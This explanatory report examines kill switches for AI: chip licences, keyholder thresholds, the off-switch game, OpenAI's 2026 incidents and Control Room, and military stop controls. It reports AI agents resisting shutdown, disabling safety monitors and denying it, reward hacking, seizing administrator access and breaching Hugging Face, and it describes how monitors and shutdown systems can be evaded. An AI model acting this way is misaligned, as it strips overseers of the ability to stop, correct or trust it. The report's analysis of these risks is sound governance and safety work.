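The argument over disabling chips is likely to return in 2027. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill revives his plan, described in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Either measure would be a kill switch, because whoever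 issues the licences could stop a chip by withholding one.

CNAS, another Washington think tank, had made the case for such licences in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), before Nvidia's post appeared. The paper argues that chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor. Much of the technology is already in use. iPhones, for example, block unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The licences would apply mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which partly answers Nvidia's warning about scanners and radar. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) acknowledged that hardware controls can be well or badly designed, and gave Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as an example of good design.

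Disclosing a seller's remote kill switch to the buyer addresses the complaint about hidden access, but it does not give the buyer control of the switch.

### From operating licences to embedded off-switches

In the 2024 CNAS design, each chip has a security module that checks for a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the licence has expired, the module blocks the chip. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, explains that the issuer could cut off access by refusing to renew the licence.

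CNAS recognised that commercial security features are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection. In the meantime, it suggested early versions in firmware (the basic software that runs a device), followed by chips that show visible signs of tampering for inspectors to check. But the design still relied on one module per chip, so defeating that module would defeat the lock.

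Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block controls something the chip cannot work without, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data. It operates in five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero, so the circuit it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a long random number. The chip's owner would probably pass this number to the authoriser, the body that decides whether the chip may run.
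3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret signing key to produce a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit. A public key can verify signatures but cannot create them.
5. A valid licence increases the allowance, and each operation reduces it. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops.

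The random number prevents replay, in which someone saves an old licence and uses it again. A block accepts only a licence for its latest number. Because the numbers are 128 bits long, the chance that a new one matches an old one is below one in a trillion trillion, even after trillions of licences. The signature prevents forgery, and taking the chip apart does not reveal the secret key because the chip holds only the public key.

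The thousands of blocks protect against physical tampering. An attacker, who normally has to succeed only once, would have to bypass thousands of separate circuits without damaging the working parts beside them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a chip with 80 billion transistors. He also recommends mixing several block designs, including some that use no cryptography, so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip. Inspectors would take apart a sample of finished chips to detect any sabotage done in the factory.

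Petrie chose a fail-safe design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. He suggests that licences last for days so that chips can survive a network fault. As a result, a chip with a fresh licence could run for days after the authoriser decides to stop it. That delay may be acceptable for smuggled hardware, but it is far too long for an AI system in the middle of an attack.

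The switch also stops everything on the chip, so a data centre that runs civilian and military models on the same hardware would lose both. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or workloads.

Nobody has yet shown that the design in his paper works in a manufactured chip. New hardware takes years to develop and longer to replace what is already in use. A fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and operators of isolated data centres may object to sending out even the roughly 10 kilobytes needed for a licence request.

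### Who holds the signing keys

Redundant blocks protect the chip but not the signing key. If every block in every chip accepts licences from the same key, the single point of failure has moved from the hardware to the authoriser. Petrie considers three ways in which this could go wrong:

- **Theft:** A thief who obtains the key can sign unlimited licences and keep chips running against the authoriser's wishes. Petrie's defences are to require several independent parties to sign, to keep keys in specialised secure hardware, and to use different keys for different batches of chips.
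- **Destruction:** If every copy of the key is lost, nobody can renew a licence, and the chips stop for good. The authoriser therefore needs encrypted backups in several places.
- **A broken connection:** If licences cannot reach the chips before their allowances run out, the chips stop. Satellite links or physical delivery can serve as a backup.

Someone who steals the key can therefore block the trigger but can't use the key to switch anything off. This weakens Nvidia's argument, at least against this design. To cause an outage, a hacker has to destroy every copy of the key or keep the connection down for days.

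The authoriser, by contrast, can stop every chip by withholding renewal, and no circuit can distinguish an honest refusal from a corrupt one. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, though he mentions domestic regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement. For a foreign buyer, this is the most important question. If the United States held the only key, China's fear of remote shutdown would be justified. Sharing the key among countries would reassure buyers only if no country could withhold renewal alone, which would also prevent any one country from stopping the chips by itself.

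### How many keyholders should approve a shutdown

A software switch raises the same question of how many people must agree before it works. As a hypothetical example, suppose five keyholders can approve a shutdown. Each has a 2% chance per year of being compromised, meaning an attacker steals the key or controls its holder. When a rightful order arrives, each has a 5% chance of being unreachable. Assume these events are independent.

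If one approval is enough, an attacker needs to compromise only one of the five. The chance of that in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If all five must approve, a single absence blocks a rightful order, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. For the rules in between, the calculation adds up the chances of each combination that would cause a failure. With three approvals, for example, an unauthorised trigger requires three, four or five compromised keyholders:

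10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008%

| Approvals needed | Unauthorised trigger, per year | Blocked trigger, per rightful order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 22.6% |

Requiring approval from two or three of the five keyholders makes both failures rare. Requiring all five adds almost no security and would block more than 20% of rightful orders. It also gives every keyholder a veto, so an attacker could prevent a shutdown by bribing or threatening just one person.

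For chip licences, the two columns swap roles, because the keyholders approve running the chips rather than stopping them. If three of five keyholders must sign, 0.008% becomes the yearly chance that thieves can keep chips running, and 0.12% becomes the chance that a renewal fails for lack of signatures. Renewals happen far more often than shutdown orders. If they were daily, and each day's absences were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about one in three. If each licence lasts longer than the renewal interval, a missed renewal does no harm as long as the next one succeeds.

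### When keyholders share a weakness

The low figures hold only if the keyholders are independent of one another, which is hard to achieve. It is cheaper and simpler to give five people the same signing device, messaging service and employer. A flaw in the device could then expose every key, and one threat to the employer could put pressure on all five.

Suppose that each keyholder's yearly risk of compromise is still 2%, but half of it comes from a single flaw that would expose everyone. With three approvals required, the chance of an unauthorised trigger rises roughly 130-fold, from 0.008% to 1.0%. Requiring all five approvals leaves it at 1.0%, because the shared flaw exposes all five keys.

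The same thing happens with blocked triggers. If half of a keyholder's 5% chance of being unreachable comes from one event that cuts off everyone, such as a network failure, the three-approval rule blocks 2.5% of rightful orders instead of 0.12%. Letting any one keyholder act alone would still leave the figure at 2.5%, because the event cuts off every keyholder at once.

A crisis makes keyholders harder to reach even if they share no device or network. If each keyholder had a 30% chance of being unreachable during a war or a major cyberattack, the three-approval rule would block about 16% of rightful orders. An enemy can time an attack for such a crisis, so an average over quiet years understates the risk.

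A mandate should specify both the number of keyholders and how they must differ, for example in employer, location, signing device and means of communication. Five employees of one company who work in the same building and use identical devices offer much less protection than five independent keyholders.

The number of approvals required can also depend on how much damage a mistaken shutdown would do. One keyholder might be able to pause a system for an hour, after which it restarts unless two more have approved a longer shutdown. An attacker with one stolen key could then cause only a short interruption, as long as that key could not renew the pause. A system that people rely on constantly would need a backup even for that hour.

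Government orders need similar protection, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. A drafter could require each order to carry digital signatures from two officials in different agencies and a number that is valid only once, much like the random numbers in Petrie's design. Without that number, someone could copy a signed order from an old drill and use it to shut down a live system.

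## Securing the switch against AI systems

Signed orders and independent keyholders protect a kill switch against people, but an AI system can also undermine it. The system may resist its own shutdown, for instance by weakening the monitoring that would prompt it. It may also set off a switch that controls other systems, either for an attacker or because stopping those systems helps it finish a task. Developers have already seen models interfere with shutdown and monitoring. Concern about AI systems misusing other systems' switches still rests mostly on argument.

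### Why a system might resist shutdown

Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because the system cannot achieve the goal once someone has stopped it. Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, credits the argument to Stephen Omohundro, who described self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps a system achieve its other goals.

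AI agents that developers train to complete long tasks despite obstacles may resist shutdown because it is one more obstacle, although some sceptics argue that a machine will resist only if someone programs it to protect itself. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, three OpenAI models interfered with their own shutdown in 1% to 12% of runs despite an instruction to allow it, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*.

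Agents have also interfered with monitoring during ordinary work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and that one of them then denied it. OpenAI has not established whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. The answer matters for retraining the models, but in either case the switch holder loses the evidence that should prompt a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act lists sabotage of a shutdown instruction as an incident and sensibly includes no test of motive.

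### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know whether a system could have a reason to leave its off switch alone. They modelled the problem as a game between a human, who can press the switch, and a robot, which can disable it. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It moves first and has three options:

- act immediately, bypassing the human
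- propose the action and wait, with the switch still working
- switch itself off

If the robot waits, the human either allows the action or presses the switch. If she always judges correctly, she will stop the robot only when the action would do more harm than good, so waiting prevents the robot's mistakes without blocking beneficial actions. The paper proves that the robot never does worse by deferring to such a human. It does strictly better if it believes the action could turn out either well or badly, because her decision gives it useful information.

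The result changes if the robot is certain what the human wants. It then learns nothing new from her decisions, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. A big red off switch within the child's reach would make the journey more dangerous.

A numerical example shows how much human error a robot can tolerate. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, while switching off is worth zero. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is:

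0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Now suppose the robot defers to a human who makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth:

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

| Human error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 |
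| 33.3% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

The robot benefits from deferring to the human only if she errs at most one third of the time. If she errs half the time, her decision gives the robot no information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random shutdown to a lightning strike.

A more confident robot has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.95, deferring is worthwhile only while the human errs less than about 10% of the time. An overconfident system is therefore hard to correct. Making the system as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a system with no information about what people want is of little use. The paper finds that this trade-off gets worse as the system has more actions to choose from.

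### How forged orders weaken a genuine one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss attackers, but one inference from their model is that a system may have less reason to obey a switch that is less secure. An enemy who forges a shutdown order sends it whether the system's action is good or bad, so the forged order carries no information about the action. If the system cannot tell forged orders from real ones, every order becomes weaker evidence that its action is bad.

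In the example above, suppose the human errs 10% of the time and an enemy forges a stop order in a share *q* of cases. Deferring is then worth 6.8 × (1 − *q*), which falls below 4 once *q* exceeds about 41%. Few switches would face that much forgery. But if the action is good with probability 0.95 and the human errs 5% of the time, acting alone is better once forgery occurs in just over 5% of cases.

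Even a well-designed system has reason to discount a shutdown order that enemies can forge. Digital signatures remove much of this doubt, unless someone has stolen the keys. It is safer to put the stop mechanism where it works whether or not the system accepts the order.

### Objections to the model

The game assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human, which leaves out much of the problem. Developers train current models partly by rewarding results, and they cannot yet verify what goals a model has learned. If a system has a goal other than benefiting the human, her judgement about what is good for her gives it no reason to defer to her.

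The game also covers just one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An agent with internet access has many such sources.

The human who holds a switch and the AI system may each know things the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cover this case. It finds that a system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, since she may press the switch because she lacks information that the system has. This is a serious objection in practice, as a switch holder often has only a short alert to go on.

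*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original paper's statistical assumptions. Some of the original results require the robot's beliefs to follow a bell curve and human errors to follow a simple formula, which is rarely realistic. The later paper solves the game for any pattern of belief and error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Its model still assumes that the robot shares the human's interests.

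An AI system can fail by resisting shutdown, but also by provoking it, which would deprive a hospital that relies on the system of its service. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements for a system that people can shut down safely: it must stop when someone activates the mechanism, it must neither block nor force the activation, and it must otherwise do its job effectively.

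### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the game, the human can err by allowing a harmful action as well as by stopping a good one. OpenAI's staff made that mistake before their agents attacked Hugging Face. The company had switched off some safeguards for its hacking test so that the results would show what the models could really do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, it had several chances to intervene:

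- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to agents that were using a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' heavy use of the service made it unavailable. Staff discovered that the agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and repaired it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.
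- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A better switch would not have helped on 27 June, because the people who could have used the switch decided not to.

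The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles this way. It also found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange the longer they worked.

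This supports part of Omohundro's argument. The agents acquired access and credentials because these helped with the task, although nobody had given them the goal of acquiring either. Their behavior is weaker evidence that they would resist shutdown. Some models tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, but OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

Once OpenAI decided to act, stopping everything still took days. It halted the active tests on 20 July and by 23 July believed it had shut down all work on the model family behind most of the attack. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. The models were running on the company's own infrastructure, where a shutdown should be easiest. A mandate should therefore require developers to keep an up-to-date list of every running model, including experimental versions that few people use.

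### From a 30-minute limit to automatic shutdown

After the incident, OpenAI set time limits for staff and began to automate the shutdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages, from simple detectors that check a model's internal activity to automated investigators that examine its reasoning and actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the whole process could take an hour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers.

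An hour would have been fast enough in July. When OpenAI tested its new monitoring on the recorded activity, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an attack it had already studied closely, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar attack.

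The new procedure soon failed in a live incident. In September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run "did not stop automatically as expected", and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports. Partial automation may have made the problem worse, since people who expect a machine to act have less reason to act themselves. A procedure should state who must stop the system if the automatic stop fails, and how soon.

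OpenAI had already told two members of Congress on 2 September that it was building automatic shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Its technical report describes plans to end a test automatically if the staff on call don't respond quickly. On 9 November the company announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

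1. Each research job registers with Control Room and receives its own ID.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If someone has ordered the job to stop, or a monitoring system has, Control Room refuses permission and the job gets no more output.

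The cut-off can take up to 35 seconds after the order because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research program's access to model output through the controlled system without the program's cooperation, even if the program keeps running. This is the right place for the switch if the agent might resist, but a copy of the model that runs without requesting permission would escape it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI therefore keeps checking for models that run outside the system. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, while the company's public products have separate shutdown tools.

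### What automation gains and what it risks

An automatic stop matters most when an attack moves faster than people can decide. In July, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. People who needed an hour to respond could have interrupted that attack, but they might be too late for one that took 20 minutes. An automatic stop also prevents tired or hesitant staff from letting a dangerous test continue.

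The main drawback is false alarms, which can outnumber real ones even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and one is dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous jobs and flags only 0.1% of safe ones would still stop about ten safe jobs a day, so more than nine in ten of its shutdowns would be mistakes.

Ten interruptions a day may be acceptable for a research laboratory's experiments but would not be for a hospital's AI service, and stopping a weapon by mistake could be even worse. If a job can safely resume, the monitor could pause it and let a person decide whether to end it.

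CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how many false alerts have stopped jobs. A regulator would need both to judge whether such a system is ready for services that people depend on.

Automation gives attackers another way to cause a shutdown. Someone who can make a harmless agent look dangerous to its monitor could shut the agent down without stealing a key. Similarly, because Control Room is fail-safe, anyone who can crash it can stop all the research that depends on it.

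An automatic stop also can't respond to behaviour that the monitor misses. Axios reports that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. A capable model might find such weaknesses too, so people still need a way to order a shutdown based on other evidence, such as a complaint from a company under attack.

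### When an AI system shuts down other systems

An attacker could use an AI agent to find a kill switch, steal its credentials and choose the most damaging moment to trigger it. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine*, Pleasants (2026) argues that the software that manages AI data centres is a likely target for AI-assisted attacks. He cites a 2022 attack in which Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, used a Ukrainian power grid's own management software to cut the electricity during a missile strike. However, people carried out that attack, and the article gives no example of an AI system using such controls against other AI.

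An agent might also shut down another system for its own ends, perhaps to free up computing power or remove a monitor that is blocking its task. The October incidents are the closest examples, because OpenAI's monitoring relies largely on other AI models. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* also reports, second-hand, that a long-running OpenAI model attempted a command that could have ended several other processes. That could have been an ordinary mistake, and it is weak evidence of an AI system deliberately stopping others.

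The July incident gives better reason to take the danger seriously. Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the kind of access needed to shut down other work running there. They had also caused an outage, apparently by accident, by overloading a shared service. OpenAI's report warns companies to expect models to attack "the control environment itself", and recommends several independent safeguards so that one flaw does not defeat them all.

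Automatic shutdown makes the switch harder to secure because it gives AI monitors the power to stop other AI systems. A faulty or compromised monitor could cause the outage that the switch was supposed to prevent. The safest approach is to limit how much each monitor can stop. A monitor might be able to pause only the job it watches, while a wider shutdown would need approval from several people, using devices that no AI agent can reach. Those people should also check the evidence themselves, because if they all rely on the same AI assistant's summary, they could all make the same mistake.

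## What armed forces require of a stop control

Armed forces have reason to want a way to stop their own AI systems. A weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill friendly troops, and a commander who cannot call off an attack has lost some control of the battle. But they object to a stop control that an enemy can use or that someone outside the chain of command holds.

### The duty to deactivate

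Since 2012, the Pentagon has required designers of autonomous weapons to give operators a way to switch off the weapon's functions. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate these functions, and its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats the requirement. The 2023 version also requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing.

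The 2023 directive incorporates five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for its AI in February 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the department must keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This applies to weapons and also to AI that plans, translates or sorts intelligence.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed, uses similar but weaker language. It says states should have safeguards against failure, and mentions "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" only as an example.

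None of these texts guarantees that someone can stop a weapon at every moment. The directive distinguishes "operator-supervised" weapons, which let a person end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it also allows autonomous weapons that nobody can override after launch. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. A supervised weapon can skip this review if it is meant to defend a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles, which gives designers a reason to choose supervision. In an urgent case the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons too, but the waiver does not cover the duty to provide deactivation procedures.

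### Which of these rules still stand

The Pentagon can change the directive and the 2020 principles without going to Congress, and it is already revising the directive. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the text every year. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still presented the directive as US policy in March, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The Pentagon may since have replaced the 2023 wording, so readers may want to check before relying on it.

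Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the rushed schedule. In his letter to the Secretary of Defense, he credits the directive with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination" and resist manipulation by an enemy. He fears that a hasty revision will weaken these safeguards. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that an enemy might cause an accident with a poorly tested American weapon to make the host country restrict US access to its bases.

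The administration wants AI to be controllable, but it wants the government to keep that control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises AI that is "robust, steerable, controllable", and the memorandum requires systems to respect the chain of command. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent vendors from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval.

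The 2020 principles have a different weakness, which is that project teams follow them unevenly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon applies a 2021 memo that developed the principles into six tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the answer about monitoring is worrying because a commander cannot deactivate a system for unintended behaviour that nobody has noticed.

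The GAO official who led the review pointed out that the tenets appear only in a memo, which has less force than a department instruction. The office that teaches them had filled three of its ten authorised posts. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence act would make a means of terminating an attack a legal requirement.

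The Political Declaration is voluntary, and a government can stop following it without announcing the change. Binding international rules are at least two years away. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt them quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. The countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals that may be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

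### Why a link that can stop a weapon is also a weakness

A weapon that somebody can recall needs a way to receive the order, and an enemy will attack that link. The conflict develops in five steps:

1. A commander who wants to stop a weapon after launch has to send it a signal, usually by radio.
2. The enemy can jam the signal by drowning it in noise, or send a forged one.
3. The weapon may then hear nothing. It cannot tell whether the cause is jamming, a hill or a broken antenna, or whether its commander is trying to recall it.
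4. A fail-safe weapon then stops, so the enemy needs only a jammer and no codes.
5. A fail-operational weapon carries on, but its own commander cannot stop it until the link returns.

Digital signatures protect against forged orders but not against jamming, which can stop a signed order from arriving. Some methods of checking a signature also require the weapon to transmit a fresh random number before it accepts an order, and this transmission can reveal its location. Loading a list of single-use codes before launch avoids this problem.

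The Department of Defense accepts that a weapon has to work despite interference. Its definition of a failure includes jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and degraded communications. The department's directive requires designers to reduce the risk of attacks on the wrong target to an acceptable level, but not to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets". A weapon that stopped whenever it lost contact would carry little risk of attacking the wrong target, but an enemy with a good jammer could make it useless.

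Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, such as an armed drone, could not choose new targets if it lost communications, but it could still attack targets an operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost communications. It still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, so the limit still applies to weapons in that class. But it no longer specifies what an armed drone must do when the link fails.

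A hypothetical example shows the tradeoff between fail-safe and fail-operational design. Suppose an army launches 1,000 autonomous munitions. The commander will want to recall 10 of them, perhaps because civilians have entered the area. The enemy jams 60% of the links, whether or not a recall is needed.

| | Fail-safe | Fail-operational |
|---|---|---|
| Proper attacks completed | 396 | 990 |
| Proper attacks lost to jamming | 594 | 0 |
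| Attacks the commander recalls or the design stops | 10 | 4 |
| Attacks that go ahead although the commander wants to stop them | 0 | 6 |

The fail-operational design completes 594 more proper attacks, but also six wrongful ones. It is the better choice only if a wrongful attack does less than 99 times as much harm as a proper attack does good. An army fighting for survival may well accept that ratio against tanks in open country, but it should not accept it near a crowded town.

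The figures also understate the problem with fail-safe weapons, because they are based on a fixed amount of jamming. An enemy who discovers that jamming stops every weapon it reaches will buy more jammers.

Designers can shorten the period in which a weapon might miss a recall, as drones in Ukraine show. Many have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. At 25 metres a second, a drone covers that distance in 20 seconds. If the operator chose the target beforehand and could see it until the AI took over, the drone might miss a recall only if the need for one arose in those 20 seconds. AI control that might miss a recall is much more dangerous in a weapon that searches for its own targets for an hour.

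Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. Those limits are a weak safeguard when drones are being jammed, because a unit that keeps losing its drones has a strong reason to use the autonomous mode. A drafter who wants a person to approve each target should require a technical lock on the autonomous mode as well as a rule against using it.

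A time limit avoids part of the conflict because it needs no communications link. If a munition disarms itself after 20 minutes, the enemy cannot make it disarm sooner by jamming, and the commander does not have to send a signal. A geographic limit works in a similar way but is easier to fool, since an enemy can spoof the satellite signals the weapon uses to find its position. Neither limit helps with a mistake that happens within the allowed time or area.

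### A planning assistant, a cyber-defence agent and a munition

Much military AI never flies, and the right response to a lost link depends on what the system does.

| | Planning assistant | Cyber-defence agent | Autonomous munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a false stop | Slower staff work | An undefended network during an attack | A failed attack, or an incoming missile that gets through |
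| Harm from a missed stop | Bad advice, which staff can still reject | Legitimate users cut off, systems damaged | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops |
| Main threat to the stop order | Loss of the network, stolen credentials | An intruder on the network that carries the order | Jamming and forged signals |
| Sensible response to a lost link | Stop and use a backup | Keep a few approved defences running | Continue within preset limits, then disarm |
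| Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | No | No | Yes |

A planning assistant can usually be fail-safe. It runs on servers, so stopping it does not leave an aircraft uncontrolled in flight, and staff can return to older tools for a while. The risk grows as staff come to depend on the assistant. If they have forgotten how to plan without it, an enemy who can trigger its kill switch just before an offensive gains an advantage. An army that wants a fail-safe assistant therefore has to keep practising planning without it.

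The cyber-defence agent is the hardest of the three. If it stops when it loses contact with its supervisors, an intruder can switch it off by cutting that connection. But if it carries on with full administrator rights, it could do great damage by mistaking ordinary traffic for an attack. A partial stop is better. When the connection fails, the agent could keep blocking addresses that people have already identified as hostile, but lose the power to delete files, change passwords or disconnect other systems. The stop order should also travel over a separate network, since the intruder may control the one the agent is defending.

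A munition that is easy to stop before launch may be impossible to stop afterwards. Even if a stop order can reach the weapon, its designer has to define a safe way for it to obey. A drone might fly home, crash in an empty field or destroy itself in the air, and each of these can hurt someone. Stopping a defensive weapon can be as deadly as letting it continue. If an operator halts a ship's automatic guns by mistake while missiles are approaching, the crew may have no time to restart them.

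Directive 3000.09 covers only one of the three systems, the munition. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything else that is not a weapon. The "governable" principle applies to all three systems but does not specify what should happen when a link fails. If a legislature exempted military AI from a shutdown mandate because of the directive, neither the directive nor the mandate would provide detailed stop rules for the planning assistant and the cyber-defence agent.

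### Mines that disarm themselves

In 1907, states agreed on a fail-safe rule for naval mines and torpedoes. Article 1 of the Hague Convention on submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, forbids laying unanchored mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

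The delegates acted partly because mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had drifted into shipping lanes and kept killing sailors after the war ended. A one-hour limit still left such mines some military use, because a retreating ship could drop them in front of its pursuers.

Under this rule, the builder sets the time limit in advance and it starts running when control of the mine is lost, so nobody has to operate a switch. An enemy therefore has no signal to jam or code to steal, but the navy that laid the mine cannot deactivate it early. The convention also shows how armed forces protect themselves when they accept such a rule. States that did not yet own suitable mines had to convert their stock "as soon as possible", with no fixed date, and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined the convention.

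The comparison with AI fails in two respects. A drifting mine is of little use to the navy that laid it and may sink one of that navy's own ships, so the navy loses little when the mine becomes harmless. A planning assistant or cyber-defence agent, however, is still useful after an hour without contact. A mine also has its timer sealed inside, whereas a copy of a model's weights can run on a computer that has no timer.

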